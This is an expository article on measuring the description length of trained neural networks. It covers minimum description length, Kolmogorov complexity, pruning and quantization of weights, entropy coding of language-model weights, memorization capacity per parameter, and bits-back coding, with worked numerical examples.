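# Description length of trained neural networks: compressing weights, bounding generalization and explaining behavior

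## What does it mean to describe a trained network in bits?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A computer usually stores each weight in 16 or 32 bits, but trained weights tend to be redundant, so a better scheme can often specify the same network, or one that behaves almost identically, in far fewer bits. The description length of a network is the number of bits that a stated scheme needs to specify it. Engineers care about this number because networks with short descriptions need less storage and computation. Theorists care because work in statistics and computer science since the 1960s has linked how briefly a hypothesis can be described to how far it can be trusted on new data.

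Parameter count, the obvious measure of a network's size, reveals very little about what the network has learned. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of Inception, an image-classification network, with 1,649,402 parameters. They used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified every training image correctly, along with 85.75% of images it had never seen. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same architecture again with the same settings. It again matched every training label, but it scored 9.78% on new images, about what guessing gives.

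The empirical risk is the average loss on the training data, the population risk is the expected loss on new data from the same source, and the generalization gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk. If the loss counts mistakes, both Inception networks have an empirical risk of zero. Based on their test scores, the population risk, and therefore the gap, is about 14% for the network trained on true labels and 90% for the one trained on random labels.

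Classical learning theory bounds the gap by the capacity of the whole class of functions that an architecture can represent, which for neural networks grows with the number of weights. Because the class is the same in both runs, a bound that covers all of it must allow for the 90% gap, which makes it useless for the network that generalizes well. The problem extends beyond Inception, since Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labeling of n points in d dimensions. For the CIFAR-10 training set, this is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in their Inception network. Ten years later, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, still treat the success of such networks as an open puzzle.

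A measure that distinguishes the two networks has to be a property of the trained network, not of its architecture. Description length is one candidate.

### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to each object in a set. A decoder is a procedure, fixed in advance, that turns the codeword back into the object. The useful codes here are prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder reading a long run of bits can always find where each codeword ends.

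Suppose a network's weights take only four values. The simplest code spends two bits on each. If some values are much more common than others, a code with unequal lengths does better:

| Weight value | Share of weights | Fixed-length code | Variable-length code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| −1 | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

The variable-length code averages 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per weight, so a thousand weights take 1,750 bits instead of 2,000. The decoder needs no separators between codewords. For example, the string 0110100 splits only one way, into 0, 110, 10, 0, which gives the weights 0, −1, 1, 0.

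Why not make every codeword short? The limit is the Kraft inequality: in any prefix-free code the lengths L satisfy

sum of 2^(−L) ≤ 1.

The reason is that a codeword of length L is the beginning of a fraction 2^(−L) of all longer bit strings, and no string can begin with two different codewords, so these fractions cannot add up to more than one. In the table they are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, which is exactly one. No prefix-free code has lengths 1, 2, 2 and 3, because their fractions would add up to 9/8. Conversely, for any set of lengths that satisfies the inequality, some prefix-free code has those lengths.

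So the numbers 2^(−L) behave like probabilities, since they are positive and add up to at most one. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this match between codes and distributions his most important observation. Any distribution P yields a code with lengths L(x) = −log2 P(x), rounded up to a whole number, and any prefix-free code yields a distribution. Rounding adds at most one bit to a whole message, and researchers mostly ignore it. Choosing a code for networks is therefore the same as choosing a probability distribution over them. A bad choice makes messages longer on average. If the four weight values were equally common, the variable-length code would average 2.25 bits, a quarter of a bit more than the plain one. That excess is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one that corresponds to the code.

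The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, as Grünwald notes, anybody can design a code that gives the observed string the codeword "1". With a code fixed beforehand, random data hardly ever compress, because there are too few short codewords. The chance of saving more than k bits on a run of coin tosses is below 2^(−k), so the chance of saving more than 20 bits is less than one in a million.

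This already distinguishes the two Inception networks. A random label from ten classes carries log2 10, or about 3.32 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits. Anyone who has the training images can run the network on them and recover the labels, so a description of the network is also a description of the labels. A code chosen before the labels were drawn therefore almost certainly cannot specify the network trained on random labels in much less than 166,000 bits, even if the receiver has the images. The argument gives no such lower bound for the network trained on true labels, because those labels are not random once the images are known. The bound is only about a tenth of a bit per parameter, compared with 32 bits in ordinary storage.

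### The two-part code

Jorma Rissanen turned this way of thinking into a method of inference in 1978, under the name of minimum description length; Wallace and Boulton had published a close relative ten years earlier. In its simplest form the method picks the hypothesis H that minimizes

L(H) + L(D | H),

the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data D when the hypothesis is available to help. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, present it as a transmission between two people. Alice and Bob both have the images, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. She first sends a network, then whatever Bob still needs in order to recover the labels from the network's predictions.

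In the data part, a correct label to which the network gives probability p takes −log2 p bits to encode. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that this is exactly the cross-entropy loss, which training a classifier normally reduces. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Training on this loss alone shortens the data part but does not penalize the length of the model part.

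Shortening one part tends to lengthen the other. Grünwald illustrates this with curve fitting. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through any n points, leaving no errors to send, but its coefficients take many bits. A straight line takes few bits to send but leaves large errors. The total is smallest for a curve of intermediate complexity that misses the points slightly.

Sending the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels with no model takes about 166,000 bits. If a network gave every correct label a probability of 0.9, the labels would take 0.152 bits each, or 7,600 in total, so using the network would shorten the whole message only if Alice could send the network in fewer than about 158,000 bits. At 32 bits each, Inception's weights take 53 million bits, and even one bit per weight would be ten times too many. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, observe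 that a two-part code for a network has to round the weights, and that coarser rounding shortens the model part but may lengthen the data part. Pruning (setting weights to zero) and quantization (allowing only a few values) are the usual ways to try to get the average well below one bit per weight.

### The shortest possible description

A network's description length depends on the choice of code. Shaw and colleagues identify this as a central difficulty, since the minimum of the two-part sum depends on a potentially arbitrary distribution over weights. This raises the question of whether any code is best.

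In a limited sense there is. Let the decoder be a general-purpose programming language, and let a description of an object be any program that outputs it. The length of the shortest such program is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. The choice of language matters only up to a constant, for a reason that Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, explains with self-extracting archives. If a friend lacks the program to unpack a file, one can send the unpacking program along with it. So if V is any other decoder, and v is a program that implements V in the chosen language U, then

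C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + |v|

for every x, where C_U(x) and C_V(x) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of x under each decoder and |v| is the length of v.

No algorithm can compute this quantity. Suppose one could. Then a short program could search for the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits and print it. That program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. One can approach the value from above by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest one that prints the string, but one never learns whether a shorter one exists. Every practical compression scheme for networks likewise gives only an upper bound on the complexity, equal to the compressed size plus the size of the decoder, and doesn't show how much lower the true value is.

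Proving that a given network has no short description is close to hopeless. Gregory Chaitin proved that any sound formal theory has a limit above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. Shen roughly estimates that for most natural choices this limit is no higher than 100,000 bits. The lower bound of 166,000 bits for random labels is consistent with this because it applies to nearly all possible draws of labels, not to any particular draw.

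The upper bound also depends on what the decoder already holds, so a figure in bits means little without that information. Shen defines conditional complexity as the length of the shortest description of x for a receiver who has y. For example, if a pseudorandom number generator fills in the 1.65 million weights of an untrained network, the values look like noise to an ordinary file compressor. But a decoder that contains the generator and the layout of the network needs only the seed, perhaps 32 bits. Similarly, a network fine-tuned slightly from a public model may have a short description for a receiver who has that model and a long one for a receiver who does not.

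### Weights, function and explanation

So far "the network" has been doing duty for several things with different lengths. A very small example pulls them apart. The following network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
output = h1 − 2·h2

The network computes exclusive-or (XOR), so its output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The weight vector is a list of eight numbers: (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, −1) for the inputs and offsets of the two hidden units, and (1, −2) for the output. On these inputs, the function is a table with four entries, so four bits specify it. One explanation, which appears in neither the list nor the table, is that one hidden unit responds if any input is on, the other responds only if both are, and the output uses the second to cancel the first.

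Now swap the hidden units. The list becomes (1, 1, −1), (1, 1, 0), (−2, 1), a different weight vector, and the function has not changed at all. The same holds for any network of the form W2·σ(W1·x), where W1 and W2 are weight matrices and σ acts on each hidden unit separately. If a matrix P reorders the units and its transpose Pᵀ undoes the reordering, then

W2·Pᵀ·σ(P·W1·x) = W2·Pᵀ·P·σ(W1·x) = W2·σ(W1·x).

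A layer of d hidden units has d! such orderings. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalog many other symmetries. With the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have continuous families of equivalent weights inside their attention layers.

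One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained has 1,209,866 parameters and a single hidden layer of 512 units. Those units can be ordered in 512! ways, so specifying their order takes about 3,900 bits, or a hundredth of a percent of the network's size at 32 bits per parameter. The ordering therefore accounts for almost none of the redundancy in stored weights, but it shows that a code for weight vectors uses bits to record distinctions that don't affect behavior.

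Anyone with the weights can run the network, so the shortest description of the function is at most a constant longer than the shortest description of the weights. But the description of the weights can be arbitrarily longer than that of the function. For example, adding a thousand hidden units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero adds thousands of incompressible numbers to the weight vector without changing the function. A tighter link exists only for the most compact network that computes a given function. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved such a link for transformers that apply the same block in a loop and store their weights at a fixed precision. As functions grow more complex, the smallest total weight size (a suitably scaled norm) needed to compute a function with Kolmogorov complexity K approaches K / log2 K. The logarithm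 comes from the bits needed to specify the position of each nonzero weight. Training need not find this smallest network. Shaw and colleagues built by hand a highly compressible transformer for an algorithmic task, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to reach such a solution, even when the training objective rewarded short descriptions.

Even a fixed set of weights can have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm plus a mapping that specifies where in the network each step happens. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR perfectly. The network was small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different subsets of it computed XOR on their own, and a single subset could be interpreted as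 logic gates in several consistent ways. They also tested two rival algorithms by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and making the matching change in the neurons. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. The same weights, computing the same function, therefore had many incompatible explanations that met the field's own criteria. Conversely, in the formal framework of *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), many settings of the weights can share a single interpretation.

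## How many bits remain after pruning, quantizing and coding the weights?

The most direct way to shorten the description of a trained network is to keep its architecture and write the final weights in fewer bits. *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) does this by pruning, quantizing and coding the weights in one pipeline, and it became a standard reference for the field.

### The Deep Compression pipeline

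Han and colleagues first pruned the networks by setting every weight below a threshold size to zero after ordinary training. They then trained the remaining weights further to compensate. Pruning left 11% of the weights in AlexNet and 7.5% in VGG-16, two networks that classify photographs. A description of a pruned network also has to specify where the remaining weights are, so they recorded the gap from each one to the next, mostly in four or five bits. When a gap was too long for that, they inserted a filler zero and started counting again.

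The second step is quantization. In each layer, a clustering algorithm sorted the surviving weights into groups, and every weight in a group took the same value. The file holds a short list of these shared values, called a codebook, and an index into that list for each weight. AlexNet needed 256 shared values (8-bit indices) in its convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, and 32 (5-bit indices) in its fully connected layers. Han and colleagues then trained the shared values, updating each one with the sum of the gradients for all the weights in its group.

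The last step, Huffman coding, gives shorter codewords to the more common indices and gaps. It saved another 20% to 30% without changing the network.

| Network | Weights | Size before | Size after | Ratio | Bits per original weight | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 266,000 | 1,070 kB | 27 kB | 40 | 0.80 | 1.64% | 1.58% |
| LeNet-5 | 431,000 | 1,720 kB | 44 kB | 39 | 0.82 | 0.80% | 0.74% |
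| AlexNet | 61 million | 240 MB | 6.9 MB | 35 | 0.92 | 42.78% | 42.78% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 552 MB | 11.3 MB | 49 | 0.66 | 31.50% | 31.17% |

Pruning and quantization together compressed AlexNet to 3% of its original size without loss of accuracy, whereas with either one alone, accuracy began to drop significantly below about 8%. The three fully connected layers, which held 59 million of the network's 61 million weights, each shrank to 6% of their original size or less, while the first convolutional layer kept 84% of its weights and shrank only to 21%. Compression ratios as high as 35 or 49 therefore depend partly on an architecture with a few very large, highly redundant layers.

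A round example shows where the bits go. Take one million 32-bit weights, or 4 MB, and prune them to 10%. The number of ways to choose 100,000 positions out of a million is about 2 to the power 10^6 × H(0.1), where

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p),

and H(0.1) is about 0.469. So the positions cost about 469,000 bits. If the survivors take 16 shared values, their indices cost at most 4 bits each, or 400,000 bits, and less if some values are more common than others. A codebook of 16 values at 16 bits each adds 256 bits. The total is about 869,000 bits, or 109 kB, which is some 37 times smaller than the original. Each surviving weight costs 8.7 bits, close to the figure of a little over 8 bits for the compressed AlexNet. More than half of this goes on saying where the weights are.

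Pruning can also be part of training. In *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, Barth and von Petersenn (2025) add a penalty to the loss proportional to the number of nonzero weights, so that training approximately minimizes the two-part code. They justify counting weights by arguing that a clever code for the weights relies on a probability distribution, which must itself be described using another distribution, and so on. The regress ends at a uniform distribution over a grid, where the description length is the number of weights times the bits per weight. This length is computable, but it leaves out the bits needed to record the positions of the nonzero weights.

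Deep Compression reduces all four networks to less than one bit per weight, but each is still longer than the labels it was trained on, so a two-part code takes more bits than sending the labels alone. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labeled images in 1,000 classes. Sending those labels with no model takes about 12 million bits, while the compressed AlexNet takes 55 million. LeNet-300-100 comes closest, at about 216,000 bits against 199,000 for the labels of its 60,000 handwritten digits.

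### Language models: what exact coding saves

Language models usually store each weight in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the weight's rough size) and seven for the mantissa (the digits that refine it). In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of each field, meaning the average number of bits an ideal code needs per value if it encodes each value separately. The entropy of the sign and mantissa was close to their full length, but that of the exponent was only about 2.6 bits out of 8, and only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred. Their format, DFloat11, applies Huffman coding to the exponents and leaves the other bits unchanged, so a weight takes about 11 bits on average. The 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 shrinks from 812 to 551 GB, and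 its outputs stay bit-for-bit identical.

Newer measurements agree. *ZipServ* (2026) reports exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits for Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, which puts the limit for this kind of coding at about 10.6 bits per weight. *NeuralZip* (2026) reports 2.69 to 3.35 bits for the exponent and 6.97 bits for the mantissa. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) showed that the same method works on models stored in 8-bit floating point. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it saves up to 26.9% on these models, which leaves as few as about 5.8 bits per weight.

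Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a much larger figure in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, writing that lossless coding could in theory shrink stored models up to tenfold. For BF16, they too find 11 to 12 bits of entropy per weight. The tenfold figure applies to plain 4-bit formats, in which a few very large weights stretch the scale and most of the other weights are rounded to a handful of values. This rounding has already erased the differences between those weights, so the ratio reflects the format's inefficiency more than how few bits the original network needs. For carefully designed 4-bit and 8-bit formats, Tan and colleagues find that the weights take only 1.1 to 1.3 times as much storage as their entropy requires.

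They also treat this entropy as a lower bound for every lossless code, but it applies only to codes that treat the weights as independent draws. When *NeuralZip* coded exponents in groups of four, the entropy fell by 0.016 to 0.429 bits per exponent, so neighboring weights carry a little information about each other. The most extreme case of dependence between weights is the untrained network whose weights all come from one 32-bit seed.

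### Language models: what rounding costs

Going much below 11 bits means changing the weights. If the grid of allowed values is fine, with spacing Δ, the entropy of the rounded weights is approximately

H ≈ h − log2 Δ,

where h depends only on how spread out the original weights are. Doubling the spacing therefore saves one bit per weight. The approximation weakens on coarse grids. At around 4 bits per weight, *LazyWeights* (2026) reports that widening the spacing by half saved 0.46 bits per weight in a Mistral model, where the formula gives 0.58. A method can also choose the grid with the coding step in mind. The one in *Float8@2bits* (2026) adjusts the scale of each group of weights until the rounded values approach a chosen entropy, then codes them, so the average does not have to be a whole number of bits.

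Researchers usually report the damage from compression as a rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss in nats per token (a word or piece of a word). *EntroPack* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, has a perplexity of 6.16 in BF16 on a standard set of Wikipedia text. At roughly 7 to 8 bits per weight, several methods score between 6.13 and 6.19. At lower rates the perplexity rises to as much as 6.50, at which point encoding each token takes about 0.08 bits more than in BF16. *LazyWeights* treats a 1% rise as near-lossless and a 3.5% rise as small but usable. According to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), the best current methods reach 4 bits per parameter or fewer with minor loss.

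Perplexity can miss changes in a model's predictions. *QAM-W* (2026) instead measures the KL divergence between the original and compressed models' predictions. It is about 0.1 at 4 bits per weight, 0.003 at 5.5 and 0.001 at 8.1, but each rate used a different method, so the differences reflect the method as well as the number of bits. Zhang, Sui and colleagues point to cases where even 8 bits seemed to hurt performance. One small reasoning model's score fell from 48.8% to 44.3% on a set of mathematics, science and coding tests. But the quantization also covered intermediate values computed as the model runs, so quantizing the weights may not have caused the drop.

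Quoted bit widths can understate the actual size, because quantized formats also store a scale for each small group of weights. *BitShare* (2026) reports 3.148 bits per weight for a nominal 3-bit format and 2.141 for a 2-bit one. Variable-length codes are also harder to use in computation, because the matrix hardware in current processors works on fixed-width numbers. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains that entropy coding therefore saves storage and data transfer, but the processor has to expand the weights before multiplying with them.

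The mantissa of a stored weight is almost incompressible, yet most of it can be removed with little effect on the predictions. The exponent compresses well, but for reasons that have little to do with learning. Random draws from a standard normal distribution, which contain nothing learned, have an exponent entropy of about 2.5 bits, because 57% of them have one of two neighboring exponents. So the 11 bits per weight left after exact coding mostly reflect the number format and the weights' bell-shaped distribution.

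### How much can a parameter remember?

One can measure how much information a network has learned by training it on data whose information content is known exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace. They chose these at random, except for the workplace, which was determined by the employer. Each person's details contain about 48 bits of information, not counting the name. They wrote the details into short English biographies with varied wording and trained GPT-2-style networks on them from scratch. They then used each network's predictions to calculate a lower bound on the number of bits it had stored.

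The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter across many sizes and shapes, provided that each fact came up 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. They could generally use the facts to answer questions, not just recite the biographies. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit weight can still hold 2 bits of information, so this loss reflects the rounding method and the way training had spread the facts over the weights.

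Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-2-type networks on random tokens instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and had no pattern that could help predict it. The networks had 100,000 to 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps. The amount memorized is the number of bits in the data minus the number needed to encode the data with the network's help. As the dataset grew, this amount rose, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra 16 bits stored no data.

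Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter and Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 to quantization, but Allen-Zhu and Li derived theirs from the predictions of networks they had not yet quantized. Other differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies, which contain grammar and varied phrasing that the network has to learn but that do not count toward the total, whereas every bit of Morris and colleagues' random sequences counts. Allen-Zhu and Li also count only facts that the network can recall across different wordings, while Morris and colleagues count any saving in encoding the exact sequence. The number of times the networks see each example differs too. Morris and colleagues train for a million steps with 2,048 sequences each, which shows every member of a 16,000-sequence dataset 128,000 times.

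Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the second method to small two-layer transformers learning one random label for each four-token input, and found 0.785 bits per parameter. All of these figures are lower bounds on what the architecture could hold, since better training might let it store more.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) challenge earlier findings on how capacity scales with model size. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could perfectly memorize N random facts, tuning the training heavily and showing each fact up to 40,000 times. For N between 45 and 49,920, the required width grew only logarithmically with N. They conclude that earlier work underestimated capacity because it trained models too little.

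Whether this result refutes a fixed number of bits per parameter depends largely on which parameters are counted. Basareh and colleagues exclude the embedding table, which holds one trained vector for each entity and relation, and in their experiments the number of entries grows with N. If it grows in proportion to N, the table holds on the order of N log N numbers. N random facts about N entities also carry on the order of N log N bits, so the ratio for the whole network need not rise. In any case, the ratio cannot rise forever, because a network of P parameters at 16 bits each can store at most 16P bits of random data. Basareh and colleagues also cite a proof that about √N parameters suffice to memorize N facts. Since N random yes-or-no answers carry N bits, each parameter would then have to hold about √N bits, which exceeds any fixed precision once N is large enough.

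The earlier argument about random labels implies that lossless compression almost certainly cannot shrink a network filled to capacity with random data much below that capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network that has learned something simpler may have a much shorter description.

### Same size, different content

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tracked this difference during training. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, such as multiplying two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, using 20% or 30% of the 12,769 possible equations. Such networks often show grokking, which means they soon fit the training examples but get the rest right only much later, and quite suddenly. The number of parameters stays the same throughout.

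To estimate the network's complexity at each stage, DeMoss and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation (a product of two thin matrices) where that saved space, rounded the numbers to a grid, and compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. They searched over ranks and grid spacings for the smallest file that kept the loss within a set distance of the original. In networks that went on to generalize, the compressed size rose while the networks memorized the examples and fell as they generalized. Networks trained without regularization (pressure toward simpler weights) never generalized, and their compressed size stayed high.

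The simplification before bzip2 is essential. Running bzip2 on the raw weights gave files 30 to 40 times larger, and their size hardly changed during training because noise from the random starting weights and the training process dominated. With rounding alone, the rise and fall disappeared in some of the tasks. The allowed change in loss was 1, which is large compared with the loss of about 4.7 nats from guessing among 113 answers. The training method also added noise to the weights and penalized high rank, which pushed the networks toward the kind of simplicity that makes weights compress well. The result shows that two networks of equal size, both perfect on the training data, can need very different numbers of bits, but it does not establish that simplification caused the generalization.

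A network with enough capacity to memorize its training data does not necessarily do so. Song and Ye found that small transformers on a similar task generalized without first memorizing, even when their estimated capacity exceeded the information in the training labels. Grokking tended to appear near the model size at which a network could memorize a random dataset as fast as it could learn the rule.

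*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from larger models in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. It compares how coarsely the weights can be rounded with the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how quickly the loss rises around a solution. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A grid cell of width h in d dimensions has volume h^d, so fitting it inside that region takes about (λ/d) × log2(1/ε) bits per weight. For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of grid levels at which rounding raised the loss by 0.5 nats grew linearly with the estimated λ over a large part of training (R² = 0.98). The fit leaves out some checkpoints, and a rise of 0.5 nats multiplies perplexity by 1.65, far more than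 engineers would accept. The formula also predicts that the logarithm of the number of levels, rather than the number itself, grows linearly with λ, so the experiment supports a close link between λ and the number of levels better than it supports the exact formula.

### The limit of coding the final weights

All the codes in this section start from the finished weights and use some bits for each one. Qiu and colleagues identify this as their basic limitation, because for a given method the code grows in proportion to the number of parameters, however little the network has learned. Their example is a network with billions of randomly initialized weights that trains on only a few data points. It must have a short description, since the seed, the training program and the data are enough to reproduce it. But its weights are typically neither sparse nor of low rank, and they can be rounded only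 to a limited extent. At 4 bits each, a billion such weights take 4 billion bits, the same as a billion weights trained on trillions of words. Random-subspace training avoids the problem by letting only a few numbers vary during training. For a network trained in the usual way, a shorter code has to exploit either the many other weight settings that would have worked equally well or the process that produced the weights.

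## How many bits are saved when any of many similar networks will do?

Suppose a code covers 1,024 networks, so picking one takes 10 bits, and 256 of them work equally well. The sender can use 8 bits of another message to choose among the 256. The 10 bits then carry those 8 bits as well as the network, so the network itself takes only 2 bits. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied this idea to neural networks, which usually keep working after small random changes to their weights. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with the first version, in 1990.

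### The bits-back argument

Hinton and van Camp began with a simple code that rounds every weight to the same fine grid and assumes the weights follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero. The code length grows with the sum of the squared weights, so minimizing it amounts to weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. But the code gives every weight the same precision, even though some weights could be far off without much effect on the predictions.

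They therefore replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution and trained both its mean and its standard deviation. Call the resulting distribution over networks Q, the posterior. The sender and receiver also agree on a distribution P, the prior. The sender can then transmit the training labels, to a receiver who already has the inputs, in four steps:

1. The sender draws exact weights w from Q, to within a very fine tolerance t, and uses bits from another message as the source of randomness. A value w has probability of about t × Q(w), so choosing it uses up −log2 t − log2 Q(w) bits of that message.
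2. The sender encodes w with the code that corresponds to P, which takes −log2 t − log2 P(w) bits.
3. The sender encodes the labels with the help of the network w.
4. The receiver decodes the weights and the labels, reruns the sender's training algorithm on them and so obtains Q. From Q and w, the receiver works out which bits of the other message led to w.

The tolerance cancels. On average, step 2 costs the cross-entropy H(Q,P) and step 4 returns the entropy H(Q), so the net cost of the weights is

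H(Q,P) − H(Q) = KL(Q‖P) = the average of log2 (Q(w)/P(w)) over draws w from Q.

For a single weight whose prior is a standard normal distribution and whose posterior has mean μ and standard deviation σ, this comes to

KL = log2(1/σ) + (σ² + μ² − 1)/2 × log2 e.

Suppose a weight's posterior has a mean of 0.5 and the tolerance is 2^(−20), about a millionth. If the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1, the sender transmits about 21.5 bits and the receiver recovers 18.7, for a net length of 2.8 bits. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the sender transmits 21.69 bits and the receiver recovers 21.05, for a net length of 0.64 bits. A weight that doesn't affect the predictions can have the prior as its posterior, so it adds no bits. The random incoming weights of an idle hidden unit therefore add nothing to the length of this code, although an exact code can't compress them.

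A wider Q, however, adds noise that makes the network's outputs less reliable, so the labels take more bits to encode. Training balances these extra bits against the bits saved on the weights. Hinton and van Camp also fitted the mean and standard deviation of the prior to the data, and ignored the few bits needed to send them.

The receiver can recover the bits in step 4 only if it has the labels, because it needs them to rerun the training. The argument therefore gives the number of bits that the weights take up within a message that also contains the labels. If a file contains only the network, no bits can be recovered this way.

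### Sending the position of a random draw

Relative entropy coding achieves nearly the same saving without the labels or a second message. The sender and receiver run the same pseudorandom generator from the same seed, so both have the same endless list of draws from P. The sender chooses a network from the list, using a rule that makes the choice approximately a random draw from Q, and transmits its position.

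In the simplest version, described by Qiu and colleagues, the sender accepts a draw w with probability Q(w) / (R × P(w)), where R is at least the maximum of Q/P. The accepted draws then follow Q exactly. For the weight with a standard deviation of 0.1, R is about 11, so the sender tries 11 draws on average. Better acceptance rules reduce the average message length to at most KL + log2(1 + KL) + 5 bits, where KL is KL(Q‖P). The receiver doesn't need to know Q, and with a suitable generator can produce the chosen draw without generating the earlier ones.

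The search takes about 2^KL draws. A divergence of 20 bits means about a million draws, and one of 300 bits means more draws than there are atoms in the observable universe. Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Minimal Random Code Learning*, made the method practical by splitting the weights at random into blocks and coding each block separately. A block with a budget of 16 bits needs only 65,536 draws. They pick one of these at random, with probability proportional to Q(w)/P(w). The chosen draw only approximates a sample from Q, but its position always fits in 16 bits. After coding a block, they train the remaining weights a little more to compensate for any poor choice.

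| Network and data | Code | Size | Bits per original weight | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | None | 1,720 kB | 32 | 0.7% |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | Deep Compression | 44 kB | 0.82 | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | Random draws, lowest error | 3.03 kB | 0.056 | 0.69% |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | Random draws, smallest | 1.52 kB | 0.028 | 0.96% |
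| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | None | 60 MB | 32 | 6.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Random draws, lowest error | 384 kB | 0.20 | 6.57% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Random draws, smallest | 135 kB | 0.072 | 10.0% |

At 20 bits per block, the smallest LeNet-5 takes about 600 blocks and 640 million draws. Coding it as a single block would take more than 2^12,000 draws. Some of the saving in bits comes from weight sharing rather than tolerance to noise. Havasi and colleagues forced groups of weights in the largest layers to share values, which typically improved the compression by a factor of about 1.5.

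The more accurate of the two compressed LeNet-5 networks takes about 24,000 bits and its training labels about 199,000, whereas every Deep Compression network takes at least as many bits as its labels. On CIFAR-10, even the smallest VGG-16 takes 1.08 million bits, 6.5 times as many as the labels.

### How well do noisy weights compress the data?

The length of the variational code is KL(Q‖P) for the weights plus the average number of bits that networks drawn from Q need for the labels. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, tried many architectures and found the codes surprisingly long, even though training can minimize this sum directly.

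The best variational code for CIFAR-10 took 89,000 bits in total, 54% of the 166,000 needed for the labels alone. For the handwritten digits, the paper gives a total of 22,200 bits in one place and 24,100 in another, 11% or 12% of the bits needed for the labels alone. A code that replays the training instead of sending weights took about half as many bits on CIFAR-10 and less than a fifth as many on the digits. The networks with the shortest variational codes were small and not very accurate. On CIFAR-10 they classified 61.6% or 66.5% of new images correctly (the paper again gives two figures), compared with about 93% for a good network trained in the usual way.

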